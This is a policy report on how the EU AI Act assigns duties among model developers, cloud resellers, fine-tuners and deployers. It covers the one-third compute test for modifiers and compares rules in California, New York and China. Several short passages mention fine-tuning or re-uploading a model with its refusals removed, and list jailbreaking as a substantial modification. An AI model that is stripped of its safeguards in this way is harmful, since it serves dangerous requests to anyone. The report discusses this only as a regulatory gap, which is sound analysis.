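# Who is responsible for an AI model's safety when it is sold through several clouds

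## How one model reaches users through several clouds

A large AI model consists of its weights, which are the numbers learned in training, and the design of the network that uses them. Training a leading model is slow and expensive, but copying the weights is cheap, so the same model can run in many data centres at once and several companies can sell it. The company that trained it, the developer, usually sells access through its own API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers. Cloud companies, which rent out computing over the internet, may become cloud resellers by offering the same model to their own customers. Other businesses build it into products. Anthropic, an American developer, sells its Claude models directly and also through Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

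In this report, a route is a path by which a model reaches a customer, and the host is the company that runs the model on that route. The host may be the cloud or the developer, and it is not always the company that bills the customer. The host's identity matters for safety because some protections against harmful answers are built into the model's weights and are present on every route, while others exist only where someone has installed them.

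### From a bank's chat window to the weights

Suppose a customer asks the chatbot on a bank's website why a card payment failed. The application sends the model that question along with standing instructions (answer only questions about the bank, hand complaints to staff), the earlier part of the conversation and perhaps the customer's recent transactions. Whoever wrote the application controls what it adds. That may be a downstream provider, a software company that builds the model into a chatbot and markets it. The bank is the deployer because it uses the chatbot under its own authority. A bank that writes its own chatbot can hold both roles.

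The request then goes out under the bank's cloud account. The cloud company checks the credentials, whether the bank may use this model and how much it has already used, and adds the cost to the bank's bill. A seller can also ask new customers who they are and what they want the model for, and can later suspend an account.

Before the text reaches the model, it may pass through a classifier, a separate model that scores requests or answers and can block them. The developer may supply one, the cloud may offer another, and the bank may add a third. This layer also includes logs, where a reviewer can notice an account that has tried fifty variations of the same forbidden request. Some customers have zero data retention, meaning the host stores no prompts or answers after serving the request, so reviewers have little to examine later.

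The serving software then cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), groups the request with other customers' requests, and feeds it to the processors that hold the weights. It computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, and repeats until the answer is complete. The host sets the rule for picking tokens and the maximum length of an answer. It also chooses the numerical precision of the stored weights. If it rounds them to save memory, it runs the model with slightly different numbers from the ones the developer trained.

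The model's weights don't change during this process, so the bank and every other customer get the same tendencies from training, including a tendency to refuse certain requests. The answer returns through the same layers in reverse order, and a filter at any of them can still stop it.

Regulators divide these layers into the model and the system around it, but not very clearly. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. It found 83 definitions of a system and 43 of a model, and many sources defined a model only by its relation to a system. It proposes that a model consists of trained parameters and architecture, and that a system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. By that definition, the bank's application and the filters are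 part of the system, although a classifier used as a filter is also a separate model.

Sun and colleagues recount two cases that show why the distinction between a model and the system built on it matters. A Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. It held them at fault, rather than the developer of the underlying model, because parts of the application had led the model to produce the material. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data in its training set, then let it return after its developer, OpenAI, added disclosures to the service. The disclosures changed the system but did not remove any personal data contained in the model's weights.

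Safeguards divide in much the same way. Weight-level safeguards come from training and are present wherever the same weights run. Deployment-level safeguards are those someone adds around the model, at layers the developer may not control. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the bloc's AI Act in July 2026, list both kinds among possible measures against AI-generated child abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. Data cleaning and refusal training are weight-level measures, while prompt guardrails, content filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection are deployment-level.

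The developer does not always control the final weights. Many hosts let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) warns that a company modifying another's model could override its training to refuse dangerous requests, such as those for advice on acquiring chemical weapons. A company could also cause harm unintentionally, because improving a model for a legitimate purpose can make it more useful for a dangerous one. Scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools or work through a task in steps, can add capabilities without changing the weights.

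### Three ways of running the same model

When the cloud company runs the model, the developer delivers the weights under contract and the cloud company operates the serving software. The bank's request does not have to leave the cloud company's systems. The developer's classifiers work only if the cloud company has installed them, and the developer learns of misuse only if that company reports it or gives the developer access to the records.

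In some arrangements, the cloud sells the model but the developer runs it. The customer signs up and pays through its cloud account, and its requests go to servers the developer operates. Those servers may well be in a cloud company's data centre, but the developer is still the host, so it can apply its own filters and read its own logs. The cloud still holds the customer's account and may know much more than the developer about who the customer is.

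Customers can also run the weights themselves if the developer has published them or licensed a copy. If they do this on rented cloud machines, the cloud provider supplies the hardware and may not know which model is running on it. The developer cannot add a filter to such a copy, monitor its use or reliably recall it. Williams and colleagues note that the risks from modification may be greater once a developer has released the weights.

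Recital 97 of the AI Act, reproduced in the collection *AI Act Documents*, lists libraries, APIs, direct download and physical copies as ways of putting a model on the market. The table gives the usual division of control, which contracts can change.

| Layer | Cloud runs the model | Developer runs it, cloud sells it | Customer runs the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Bank or its supplier | Bank or its supplier | Bank or its supplier |
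| Account and access | Cloud | Cloud, perhaps with checks by the developer | Bank |
| Filters and logs at the model | Cloud, perhaps with the developer's classifiers | Developer | Bank |
| Serving software | Cloud | Developer | Bank |
| Content of the weights | Developer, plus any fine-tuning on offer | Developer, plus any fine-tuning on offer | Developer at first, then anyone with a copy |

On the developer's own API there is no reseller, and the developer controls every layer below the application.

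### What EU law asks of a toy maker

The European Union regulates AI largely by a method it developed for physical goods, such as a wooden train that a Vietnamese company makes, a Dutch company imports and a shop in Lyon sells.

The manufacturer has most of the duties. Under the Toy Safety Regulation that the European Union adopted in November 2025, it must design and make the train to meet "essential safety requirements". The general requirement is that a toy must not endanger anyone who uses it as intended or in a foreseeable way, given how children behave. Particular requirements cover matters such as flammability and chemicals. The manufacturer writes technical documentation and carries out a conformity assessment to show that the toy meets the requirements. It then attaches the CE marking to declare that the toy complies. If the train later proves unsafe, the manufacturer must correct,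 withdraw or recall it.

Essential requirements set aims and leave most of the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write. Once the EU has published a standard's reference in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a toy conforming to the standard meets the requirements it covers (a "presumption of conformity"). According to the European Commission, the EU's executive, a manufacturer can bring a toy to market by verifying it against harmonised standards itself or by going to a notified body, an outside assessor that a member state has designated.

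The Dutch importer must make sure that the manufacturer has done the assessment and drawn up the documents, but it does not repeat this work. It must also test samples where the risk warrants it. The shop, as distributor, must act with due care and check for the marking, the instructions and the warnings. Both must stop selling a toy if they have reason to think it unsafe, and make sure that storage and transport do not make toys non-compliant. A company takes on the manufacturer's duties if it sells the train under its own brand, or sells it after a modification that the manufacturer had not foreseen and that adds a hazard or increases a risk.

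These rules apply from 1 August 2030. Until then, the European Union's *Directive 2009/48/EC* (2009) governs toys and gives manufacturers the same core duties of safe design, documentation and assessment.

A cloud company that hosts a model runs it for every request and may add or remove protections as it does so, unlike a shop that sells a finished toy in a closed box.

### The same scheme for AI, and a second one for models

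The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes it as a set of bans combined with a conformity regime modelled on product safety law. Lawmakers added separate rules later in the negotiations for general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and fit into many systems.

The conformity regime applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The provider, roughly whoever develops a system and markets it under its own name, has the same role as the manufacturer under the toy rules. Importers and distributors have duties as well. The Act also gives duties to deployers, such as supervising the system according to written instructions. Deployers have no real counterpart in the toy rules.

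According to the European Commission's published answers to questions about the Act, a high-risk system needs risk management, sound data, logs and a means of human oversight. After the conformity assessment, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity, attaches the CE marking and registers the system in an EU database.

Few of these duties probably apply to the bank's chatbot. A system that explains failed payments must make clear to people that they are dealing with a machine, but little else is required. If the bank uses the same model to decide who gets a loan, the system is high-risk, because Annex III of the Act lists credit assessment as a sensitive use. The heavier duties therefore come from how the model is used. When the Commission prepared its proposal, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements.

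The Act's rules for general-purpose models do not depend on how a model is used. A provider must keep technical documentation, give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, and protect it against cyberattack. The Act presumes systemic risk once training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). Models do not carry a CE marking, but providers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice or by other adequate means.

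For a model sold through several clouds, the biggest difference from the toy scheme is who has duties. The rules on AI systems cover providers, deployers, importers and distributors, but the European Commission points out that the rules on models cover only the provider. A cloud company that merely resells a model therefore has none of the distributor's duties that the shop in Lyon has for the train. It may still have other duties if it meets the legal test for a provider or offers its own system built on the model.

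Gardhouse and colleagues raise a broader doubt about the Act, which is based on the assumptions that a product has clear bounds at deployment, that its risks stay fairly stable and that the companies involved have distinct roles. They think these assumptions are workable for many conventional AI systems but can easily fail for AI agents, which act over long periods with little supervision.

### When the duties apply

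The European Union postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to start in August 2026, citing delays in standards and in national arrangements for conformity assessment. According to the law firm Cooley, the postponement did not affect the model duties, the European Commission's enforcement powers or the duty to disclose that a chatbot is a machine. The dates for models come from the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

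| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain AI practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models new to the market |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission enforcement of the model duties, with fines; chatbot disclosure |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that make child abuse material or intimate images without consent, including some that merely lack adequate safeguards |
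| 2 August 2027 | Model duties for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III, such as credit and employment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in products under Annex I, such as toys and medical devices |

For sixteen months from August 2026, the Commission can fine a model's provider for poor documentation, but a company that builds a lending system on the same model does not yet have to meet the duties for high-risk systems. Most systems already on the market when those duties begin will be exempt until their design changes significantly.

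Even after every date has passed, the bank's case would leave a difficulty. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) observe in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that a developer knows its model's limitations but not how customers will use it. A bank knows how it uses the model but may not know the model's limitations. They conclude that giving one party every duty would make it liable for things outside its knowledge and control. This conclusion suits Microsoft, which funded the research and resells models, but developers and customers do know different things.

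A model sold through several clouds raises two questions. The first is which duties fall on the developer, the cloud and the business that deploys the model. The second is where each safeguard must be placed, in the weights or at some layer around them, because a company can only operate a safeguard at a layer it controls.

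## Which company the law treats as the model's provider

The AI Act puts every duty it creates for general-purpose models on the provider, so when a model is sold through several clouds, it matters which company counts as its provider. That depends on three definitions in Article 3 and on guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025. The provider is easy to identify when a developer sells its own model under its own name, but harder when a cloud puts its brand on the model, compresses it or retrains it for a customer.

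### Three definitions in Article 3

*Article 3*, the European Commission's online edition of the Act's definitions, defines a provider as a person or body that develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, whether or not customers pay. A laboratory that never releases its model is therefore not a provider and, on the plain wording, neither is a company that only sells someone else's model.

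"Making available on the market" means supplying a system or model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. "Placing on the market" means doing so for the first time, so it happens only once for each model, however many times the developer makes the model available later. If Anthropic released a new Claude model on its own API on a Monday and Amazon added it to its catalogue on the Thursday, Monday would be the date of placing for both routes. The date of placing decides which deadline applies to the provider, and adding another cloud later should not change that date.

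### Where this leaves a cloud that only resells

A cloud that only resells a model fits none of the roles in Article 3. An importer is a person in the EU who places on the market an AI system bearing the name of someone established outside the EU. A distributor is anyone else in the supply chain who makes an AI system available. Both definitions refer only to systems, while the definitions of provider, placing on the market and making available refer to both systems and models. The law firm Freshfields also concludes that the importer and distributor roles matter only for systems. Lawmakers did not change this when they amended the Act in July 2026. Article 2, as it appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), still extends the Act to "importers and distributors of AI systems" and has no equivalent line for models.

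So nobody has to check a model made in San Francisco the way the Dutch importer has to check the wooden train. Instead, Article 54 requires a provider outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative inside it. The representative carries out the provider's duties under a written mandate and gives the authorities a contact. But it acts as the provider's agent, whereas an importer is responsible for its own decision to sell.

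One could argue that a cloud is a distributor because it sells a system. A catalogue entry usually comes with an interface, a filter and a web page for trying out prompts, and a model plus such components is a system under the definition that Sun and colleagues propose. Article 3 also defines a "general-purpose AI system" as one that is based on a general-purpose model and can serve many purposes, either directly or inside other systems. The Commission, however, counts supply through an API or a cloud computing service as supply of a model, so it evidently does not think that an interface alone turns a model into a system. This case illustrates Sun and colleagues' warning that unclear definitions leave it uncertain who has the provider's duties in complex deployments. The question has little practical effect at present, since most of a distributor's duties concern high-risk systems.

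Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, write that the Act "barely contemplates" cloud and model platforms, though these influential intermediaries could be pivotal in monitoring risks and sharing information. They attribute this gap to the late addition of the model rules, which left the Act with a chain of model provider, system provider and deployer. They propose keeping one company primarily responsible before release, then requiring every company in the chain to share what the others need to know. Amazon and Microsoft, which both resell models, gave the project support or input, but the proposal would give resellers more duties than the present law does.

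### How the Commission reads the definitions

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) are not legally binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the AI Act means. But only the Commission enforces the Act's obligations for these models, and it has announced that it will do so according to the guidelines' interpretation.

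A company that develops a model and places it on the market is the model's provider. A company is also the provider if it has another company develop the model but places it on the market itself, or if it develops a model and uploads it to an online repository that another company hosts. For a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator.

The repository is the closest of these to a cloud catalogue, but the resemblance is limited. A repository stores files for others to download, whereas a cloud reseller runs the model, charges for each request and may add or remove filters. The Commission gives no example in which C does all that. On the wording of Article 3, the answer should still be the same, because running a model is neither developing it nor having it developed.

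The Commission also lists acts that count as placing a model on the market when they first happen in the EU. These include offering the model through an API, through a cloud computing service, in a software library or for download from a public catalogue, copying it onto a customer's own machines, and building it into a chatbot or mobile app. Using the model in an internal process also counts if that process is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights. A developer therefore can't avoid the Act by selling the model only through a cloud or offering it only as part of a product.

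When a developer first supplies a model to another company on the EU market, the developer has placed the model on that market and is its provider. A company that builds the model into a system may be the provider of that system, with any duties that apply to systems, while the developer keeps its own duties for the model.

Suppose instead that an American developer supplies its model to an American software company, which builds it into a recruitment tool and sells the tool in Germany. Once the tool is placed on the EU market, the Commission treats the model as placed there too and the developer as the model's provider, even though the developer sold nothing in Europe. The developer can avoid this only by excluding, "in a clear and unequivocal way", distribution and use of the model on the EU market, including its integration into systems meant for that market. If the software company then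 sells the tool in Germany anyway, it becomes the provider of both the model and the tool.

The software company would then have to document the training of a model it did not train and publish a summary of data it has never seen. It probably could not comply, so the rule works mainly as a deterrent. The rule also has a gap for clouds, because the Commission names only the company that integrates the model into a system. If a cloud resold an excluded model unchanged to European customers, it is unclear who would be the provider until one of them built a system with it.

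### When modifying a model makes a new provider

A customer who fine-tunes a model changes its weights. Under Recital 97, a modified model can be a new model, but the Act has no test for when that happens. Under the Commission's test, a downstream company becomes a provider only when its changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

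The guidelines include a formula for estimating that figure. For some dense language models of the common transformer design, training computation is roughly

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters (the weights) and D the number of tokens in the training data. The 6 arises because the model performs about two operations per parameter to process a token and about four more to work out how each parameter should change.

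Training an invented model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations. That is above 10^25, so the Act would presume systemic risk. The threshold for a modifier is a third of the original training compute, or 1.2 × 10^25 operations. If the bank fine-tuned this model on 100 million tokens of its own correspondence, about 75 million words, that would take 6 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^8 = 2.4 × 10^20 operations, one fifty-thousandth of the threshold. The bank would need 5 trillion tokens to reach it. The number of parameters cancels out, so for ordinary fine-tuning the test is whether the modifier has trained on a third as much text as the developer did.

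A modifier may not know the original figure, for instance because the developer has kept it secret. If the modifier can't estimate it either, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold. That is a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other models. The Commission generally regards a model that generates language as general-purpose if it is above 10^23. The last column of the table uses the Commission's assumptions for Nvidia's H100 processor: a peak of 989 trillion operations a second and 50% utilisation.

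| What the modifier knows | Threshold (operations) | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| The original took 3.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 281 days |
| Only that the original has systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^24 | 78 days |
| Only that it is a general-purpose model without systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^22 | 19 hours |

The substitute figures are nearly always stricter than the real ones because they assume that the original model only just qualified for its category. (A model that the Commission had designated as systemic despite a smaller training run would be an exception.) If a developer keeps the real figure secret, its customers can therefore become providers sooner. Plenty of companies could afford 19 hours on a thousand processors, so they are more likely to reach the threshold with small models of unknown origin than the bank's example suggests. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations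 for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) also notes that the test is difficult to apply when the original figure is unknown.

The rules for counting compute can decide the outcome for a company near the one-third threshold. When the original model has systemic risk, the count includes compute used to generate non-public synthetic training data, even samples the company discarded. It excludes compute used for safety testing and for training any parent model from which the new one learned. Estimates need only be accurate to within 30%, so a company near the threshold could defend an estimate on either side of it.

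A company that modifies a model enough to count as a provider has fewer duties than a developer if the model doesn't have systemic risk. Its documentation needs to cover only the modification, and its copyright policy and data summary need to cover only the data it added. If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and meet the full set of duties for such models. The original developer remains the provider of the original model.

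None of this applies to the developer's own later work. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) says that further training by the original provider, or on its behalf, is part of the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model. A developer that doubled the computing used on its model would only have to update its documents, while a cloud that did the same work on its own behalf would become a provider.

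### Whether computing is the right test

The case for the threshold is mostly practical. A company can estimate its computing before it starts, so it can tell whether it will count as the provider without hiring a risk assessor. Because the threshold is relative, companies that modify small models are no worse off than those that modify large ones. Modifications that use a lot of computing also tend to use a lot of new data, which is the subject of the copyright and data-summary duties. The Commission concedes that computing is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do and that few modifications reach the threshold today. It expects more to reach it as companies spend more on modification.

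The main objection is that the amount of computing is a poor guide to danger. Williams and colleagues worry about a modifier overriding a model's training to refuse dangerous requests, whether or not this takes much computing. Meyers and colleagues add that computing thresholds may quickly become a poor proxy for risk as distillation (training a small model to imitate a large one), fine-tuning and specialised small models improve.

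Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose a hybrid test that keeps a computing threshold but adds "consequence scanning", in which the modifier asks whether the change introduces or amplifies a risk. As Sun and colleagues summarise the scheme, minor fine-tuning, system prompts and connecting the model to a document store would be insubstantial, while heavier fine-tuning, training on human or AI feedback, and jailbreaking would be substantial. One of Hacker and Holweg's examples is a model already trained on human feedback. Its modifier omits psychological warning signs from that training, a change that could take very little computing, and the model gives harmful advice to someone at risk of suicide.

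Another of their examples is harder to fit into any test of the model. An AI maintenance assistant draws on an outdated manual and endangers a worker. The fault lies in the documents, and nobody has changed the weights, so it seems better to leave that case to the rules on AI systems.

Hacker and Holweg also propose that the developer test the base model with standard benchmarks and that the modifier test the adapted version in its intended setting. If somebody keeps a copy of the base model, an investigator can put the same prompt to both. If the base model behaves well, that suggests the modification caused the fault. This is a sensible test, but it will not always give a clear answer. A base model may refuse a request so narrowly that harmless-looking fine-tuning removes the refusal, and Hacker and Holweg themselves treat any output as the joint product of developer and modifier. On a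 cloud, the comparison also works only if both models run at the same numerical precision and behind the same filters.

The hybrid test makes the outcome harder to predict. A start-up can count operations in an afternoon, but two careful lawyers could disagree about whether its change "amplifies a risk", and a wrong guess would leave the start-up with duties it had not planned for.

The European Commission is not quite consistent about when modifying a model makes a company its provider. Under its guidelines, the test is whether the modification significantly changes the model, including its systemic risk. Using more than a third of the original computing is only an indication of such a change, so a small modification that removes safeguards could in principle qualify. But the Commission's published answers to questions tell companies that they become providers only in exceptional circumstances,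 "specifically when" the modification uses more than a third of the original computing. A company that read this would reasonably check only the amount of computing.

The Commission's reasoning about systemic risk provides a better defence of the threshold. The Commission moves duties to the modifier above the threshold because the original provider can't reasonably foresee what such a large modification will do. By the same logic, the original provider can foresee the effects of smaller modifications and should allow for them in its own risk assessment, so they remain the developer's responsibility. Whether the developer can do much about them depends on who controls the weights. Williams and colleagues list measures that a law could require of developers, such as monitoring fine-tuning and revoking access, forbidding fine-tuning that would degrade safeguards, or turning away customers with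 a record of breaches. All of these require continuing control over access, which a developer has on its own servers, may have by contract on a cloud provider's, and loses when it publishes the weights.

The one-third rule is therefore a reasonable way to decide who writes the documents, but it is close to useless for finding dangerous modifications. The original provider's duties have to make up for that.

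### What the provider owes

The European Commission's *Article 53*, which includes the 2026 amendments, requires every provider of a general-purpose model to produce technical documentation, documentation for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a summary of training content. The technical documentation must cover training, testing and evaluation, and the authorities may ask for it. The documentation for other companies must enable them to meet their own duties under the Act, though the provider may protect its trade secrets. Providers must also cooperate with the authorities.

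A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence and publishes its weights, architecture and usage information is exempt from the two documentation duties and from appointing a representative. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The Commission reads "free" strictly, so a licence limited to research, or one that requires a further licence above a certain number of users, does not qualify.

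The provider of a model with systemic risk must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass 10^25 operations, which may be before training ends. Article 55, reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, requires the provider to evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. The provider must reduce systemic risks from the model's development and use, and secure both the model and its physical infrastructure. It must also track serious incidents and report them without undue delay.

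These duties are harder to meet when the model is sold through a cloud. The developer must make sure that the "physical infrastructure of the model" is secure, even though it may be a data centre that belongs to Amazon or Google. The developer must also mitigate risks from uses of the model that it may not see. The Commission counts a theft of the weights as a serious incident, so the developer would have to report a theft from a cloud's data centre, although the cloud would probably learn of it first. The developer's contracts with each cloud therefore have to give it the access and information it needs.

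Companies can show compliance by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. According to the European Commission's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the safety chapter applies only to the few providers subject to Article 55. Providers that follow it send two main documents to the Commission's AI Office. The Safety and Security Framework sets out how the company will judge and limit systemic risks across its models, and a Model Report for each model gives the evaluations and safeguards that justify releasing it. The chapter singles out four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.

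Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Microsoft all signed the Code in 2025. Each company's signature covers the models for which it is the provider. Amazon therefore committed to a Model Report for any systemic-risk model of its own, but made no specific commitment for the Claude models in its catalogue. Only a harmonised standard can create a presumption of conformity with the Act, so following the Code does not create one. A company that does not sign must explain how its own measures meet the Act, for example by comparing them with the Code, and can expect more requests for information.

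Meyers and colleagues point out that a provider need not monitor a model after putting it on the market if the model has no systemic risk. If such a model causes a serious incident inside another company's product, the Act does not require either company to tell the other.

The Commission may demand information, evaluate a model, require safeguards or a recall, and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026 (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions on Article 55 for providers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm acts as representative for such providers. An order to recall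 a model would go to its provider, which would then need each cloud to stop serving it.

### Hard cases

When the bank buys an unmodified Claude model through a cloud that lists it under Anthropic's name, Anthropic is the provider. If the bank builds its own system with the model, Anthropic owes it the downstream documentation, however the bank buys access. The model rules don't require the cloud to pass that documentation on, so a model developer that doesn't know who its cloud customers are must publish it or have the cloud deliver it.

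A cloud that sells the model under its own brand is the provider if it commissioned the model, like company A in the Commission's second example. If it bought access to a finished model and changed the label, the definition of a provider does not quite cover it, because it neither developed the model nor had it developed. Under the toy rules, a company that sells a toy under its own brand takes on the manufacturer's duties. The AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems but not for models. The developer probably remains the provider, since it placed the model on the market by supplying it to the cloud.

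More often, the cloud company builds the model into an assistant under its own brand. It is then the provider of the assistant, which is a system, while the developer remains the provider of the model. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the AI Office has had exclusive responsibility since July 2026 for supervising systems when the model and the system come from the same company or group. That rule would cover an assistant that Google builds on its own Gemini model, but not one it builds on Claude.

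A cloud might quantise a model to save memory, storing each weight in four bits instead of sixteen. The Commission mentions quantisation among the steps by which a provider develops a model, and treats the result as the same model when the provider does it or has it done. If the cloud does it on its own initiative to save money, the cloud is a downstream modifier. It will almost never reach the threshold for becoming a provider, which is a third of the computing used to train the original model, because quantisation needs little or no training. The developer then remains the only provider, and its evaluations may describe a version that the cloud's customers are not using.

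Distillation produces new weights, so a cloud that trained a small model on Claude's answers would have developed a model itself. The computing used to train Claude would not count towards the new model's total, though the computing used to generate the answers might.

**Fine-tuning through a cloud's API.** The bank uploads its examples, the cloud runs the training job, and the bank gets access to a customised version but never holds the weights. The bank, the cloud or the developer might be the modifier. The Commission would decide case by case, and a footnote in its guidelines says that control over the weights may be an important factor, giving fine-tuning by API as the example. This suggests that the modifier is whoever hosts the job, not the bank. If the developer hosts it, the customised version might count as the developer's own further work on the same model. If the cloud hosts it,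 the cloud is a modifier far below the threshold, so there is no new provider. Nothing in the guidelines suggests adding a cloud's jobs together, even if it runs ten thousand of them.

**Re-uploaded open weights.** Once a developer has published a model's weights in the EU, someone else who copies them to another site makes the model available again but does not place it on the market, so the developer is still the provider. The same applies to a cloud that adds the open model to its catalogue and charges for hosting. The developer should keep the open-source exemption despite those charges, as long as anyone can still get the weights for free.

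Responsibility is harder to assign when someone removes a model's refusals before re-uploading it. This takes little computing, so under the indicative criterion the uploader would probably not count as a new provider, even if the systemic risk has plainly changed. The Commission could apply its broader test of significant change, but an anonymous uploader may be impossible to find, and the site that hosts the file is not a provider.

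### Other ways to choose the responsible company

California avoids several of these questions by basing duties on who trained the model, regardless of who sells it. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026 to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. All frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model and must notify the state of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates, count as large and have the heaviest duties, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

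The law does not cover resellers, however they brand the model. It also excludes most companies that modify a model, because a company must itself have used that much computing to be covered. A company that retrained the invented model above with 1.2 × 10^25 operations would be on the edge of becoming a provider in Europe but far below the Californian threshold. The approach is clear, but it leaves out smaller developers and every company further down the supply chain.

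New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, closely follows California's law after amendments she negotiated with the legislature. It also targets large frontier developers, giving them 72 hours to report a safety incident, and is due to apply from January 2027.

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to organisations that use generative AI to offer services to the public in mainland China. These providers are responsible for the content their services generate, whether or not they trained the model. A company that develops a model without offering it to the public there is exempt. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must also pass a security assessment and file with the authorities. In practice, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator,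 requires a full filing for models and a lighter registration for applications that call a model already on file. The provider of such an application must tell users which filed model the application uses.

Under the Chinese rules, the company behind a public chatbot would be a provider even if it had rented the model. The definition also includes anyone who supplies generative AI through an API, so a cloud that sold such access to the public could also be a provider. In Europe, the cloud would have to develop the model, commission it or change it significantly to be its provider.

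## Proving that a system conforms when its model is rented

A software company that builds a recruitment tool on Claude is the provider of the tool but not of Claude. Recruitment is one of the high-risk uses in Annex III of the AI Act, so from 2 December 2027 the company will have to show that the whole tool meets the high-risk requirements, although it neither trained nor runs Claude, the tool's main component.

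Suppose a vendor sells a tool that ranks job applications for entry-level shop work, and a retailer (the deployer) uses it. The vendor assesses the tool when it runs on a Claude model on cloud A. A year later, the vendor moves the tool to cloud B, which offers a model of the same name at a lower price.

### What the vendor has to show

Article 15 of the Act requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout its life. The instructions for use must state the tool's accuracy and how the vendor measured it. The tool must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and the Act suggests backup systems for this. Gardhouse and colleagues think these measures suit tasks with a known right answer. Ranking applicants is only partly such a task. The vendor can compare the tool's choices with those of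 experienced recruiters, but recruiters disagree and may be biased.

Article 9 also requires the vendor to manage risk continuously. The vendor must identify foreseeable risks, such as lower scores for equally qualified women, and test the tool against measures and thresholds set beforehand. Both articles apply to the system as a whole, so if the tool is inaccurate because the model is, the vendor is still the company in breach.

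The vendor will carry out the conformity assessment itself. According to the recitals of the European Union's 2026 amendments, biometric systems are the only Annex III use that currently needs a notified body. Nobody outside the vendor has to check before the sale that it tested the right version of the model on the right cloud.

### What the developer must hand over

For the documentation on capabilities and limitations that Article 53(1)(b) requires the developer to give the vendor, Annex XII sets the minimum contents:

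- the tasks the model is meant for, the kinds of system it can go into, and the acceptable use policy
- the release date, the methods of distribution and the licence
- the architecture and the number of parameters
- the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs
- the software, infrastructure and instructions needed for integration, and how the model interacts with outside hardware and software
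- the type and origin of the training, testing and validation data, and how the developer curated them

Annex XII does not list test results, which belong in the separate technical documentation for the authorities. The vendor could argue, rightly it seems, that it needs them to understand the model's limitations, but the Act does not specify which results the vendor should get. Annex XII also does not mention numerical precision or filters on each cloud. The developer can write a single set of documents to cover every route, and it may not know how cloud B has configured its servers.

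### The written agreement with suppliers

Article 25(4) of the AI Act requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies a model, tool, service or component for it. The agreement must be tailored to the system and specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 25*, the European Commission's edition of the amended text). Lawmakers added the words "AI model" to the list of supplied items in July 2026. *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* (Bertuzzi, 2026) had reported in March that European Parliament officials wanted cooperation duties to extend to providers of general-purpose models.

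The article exempts suppliers that offer the public a tool or component under a free and open-source licence, unless it is a general-purpose model. A volunteer who publishes an open-source program for extracting text from CVs therefore needs no agreement with the vendor, but the developer of an open model does. Yet Article 53 may exempt that developer from providing the Annex XII documents, and the developer may never learn that the vendor exists.

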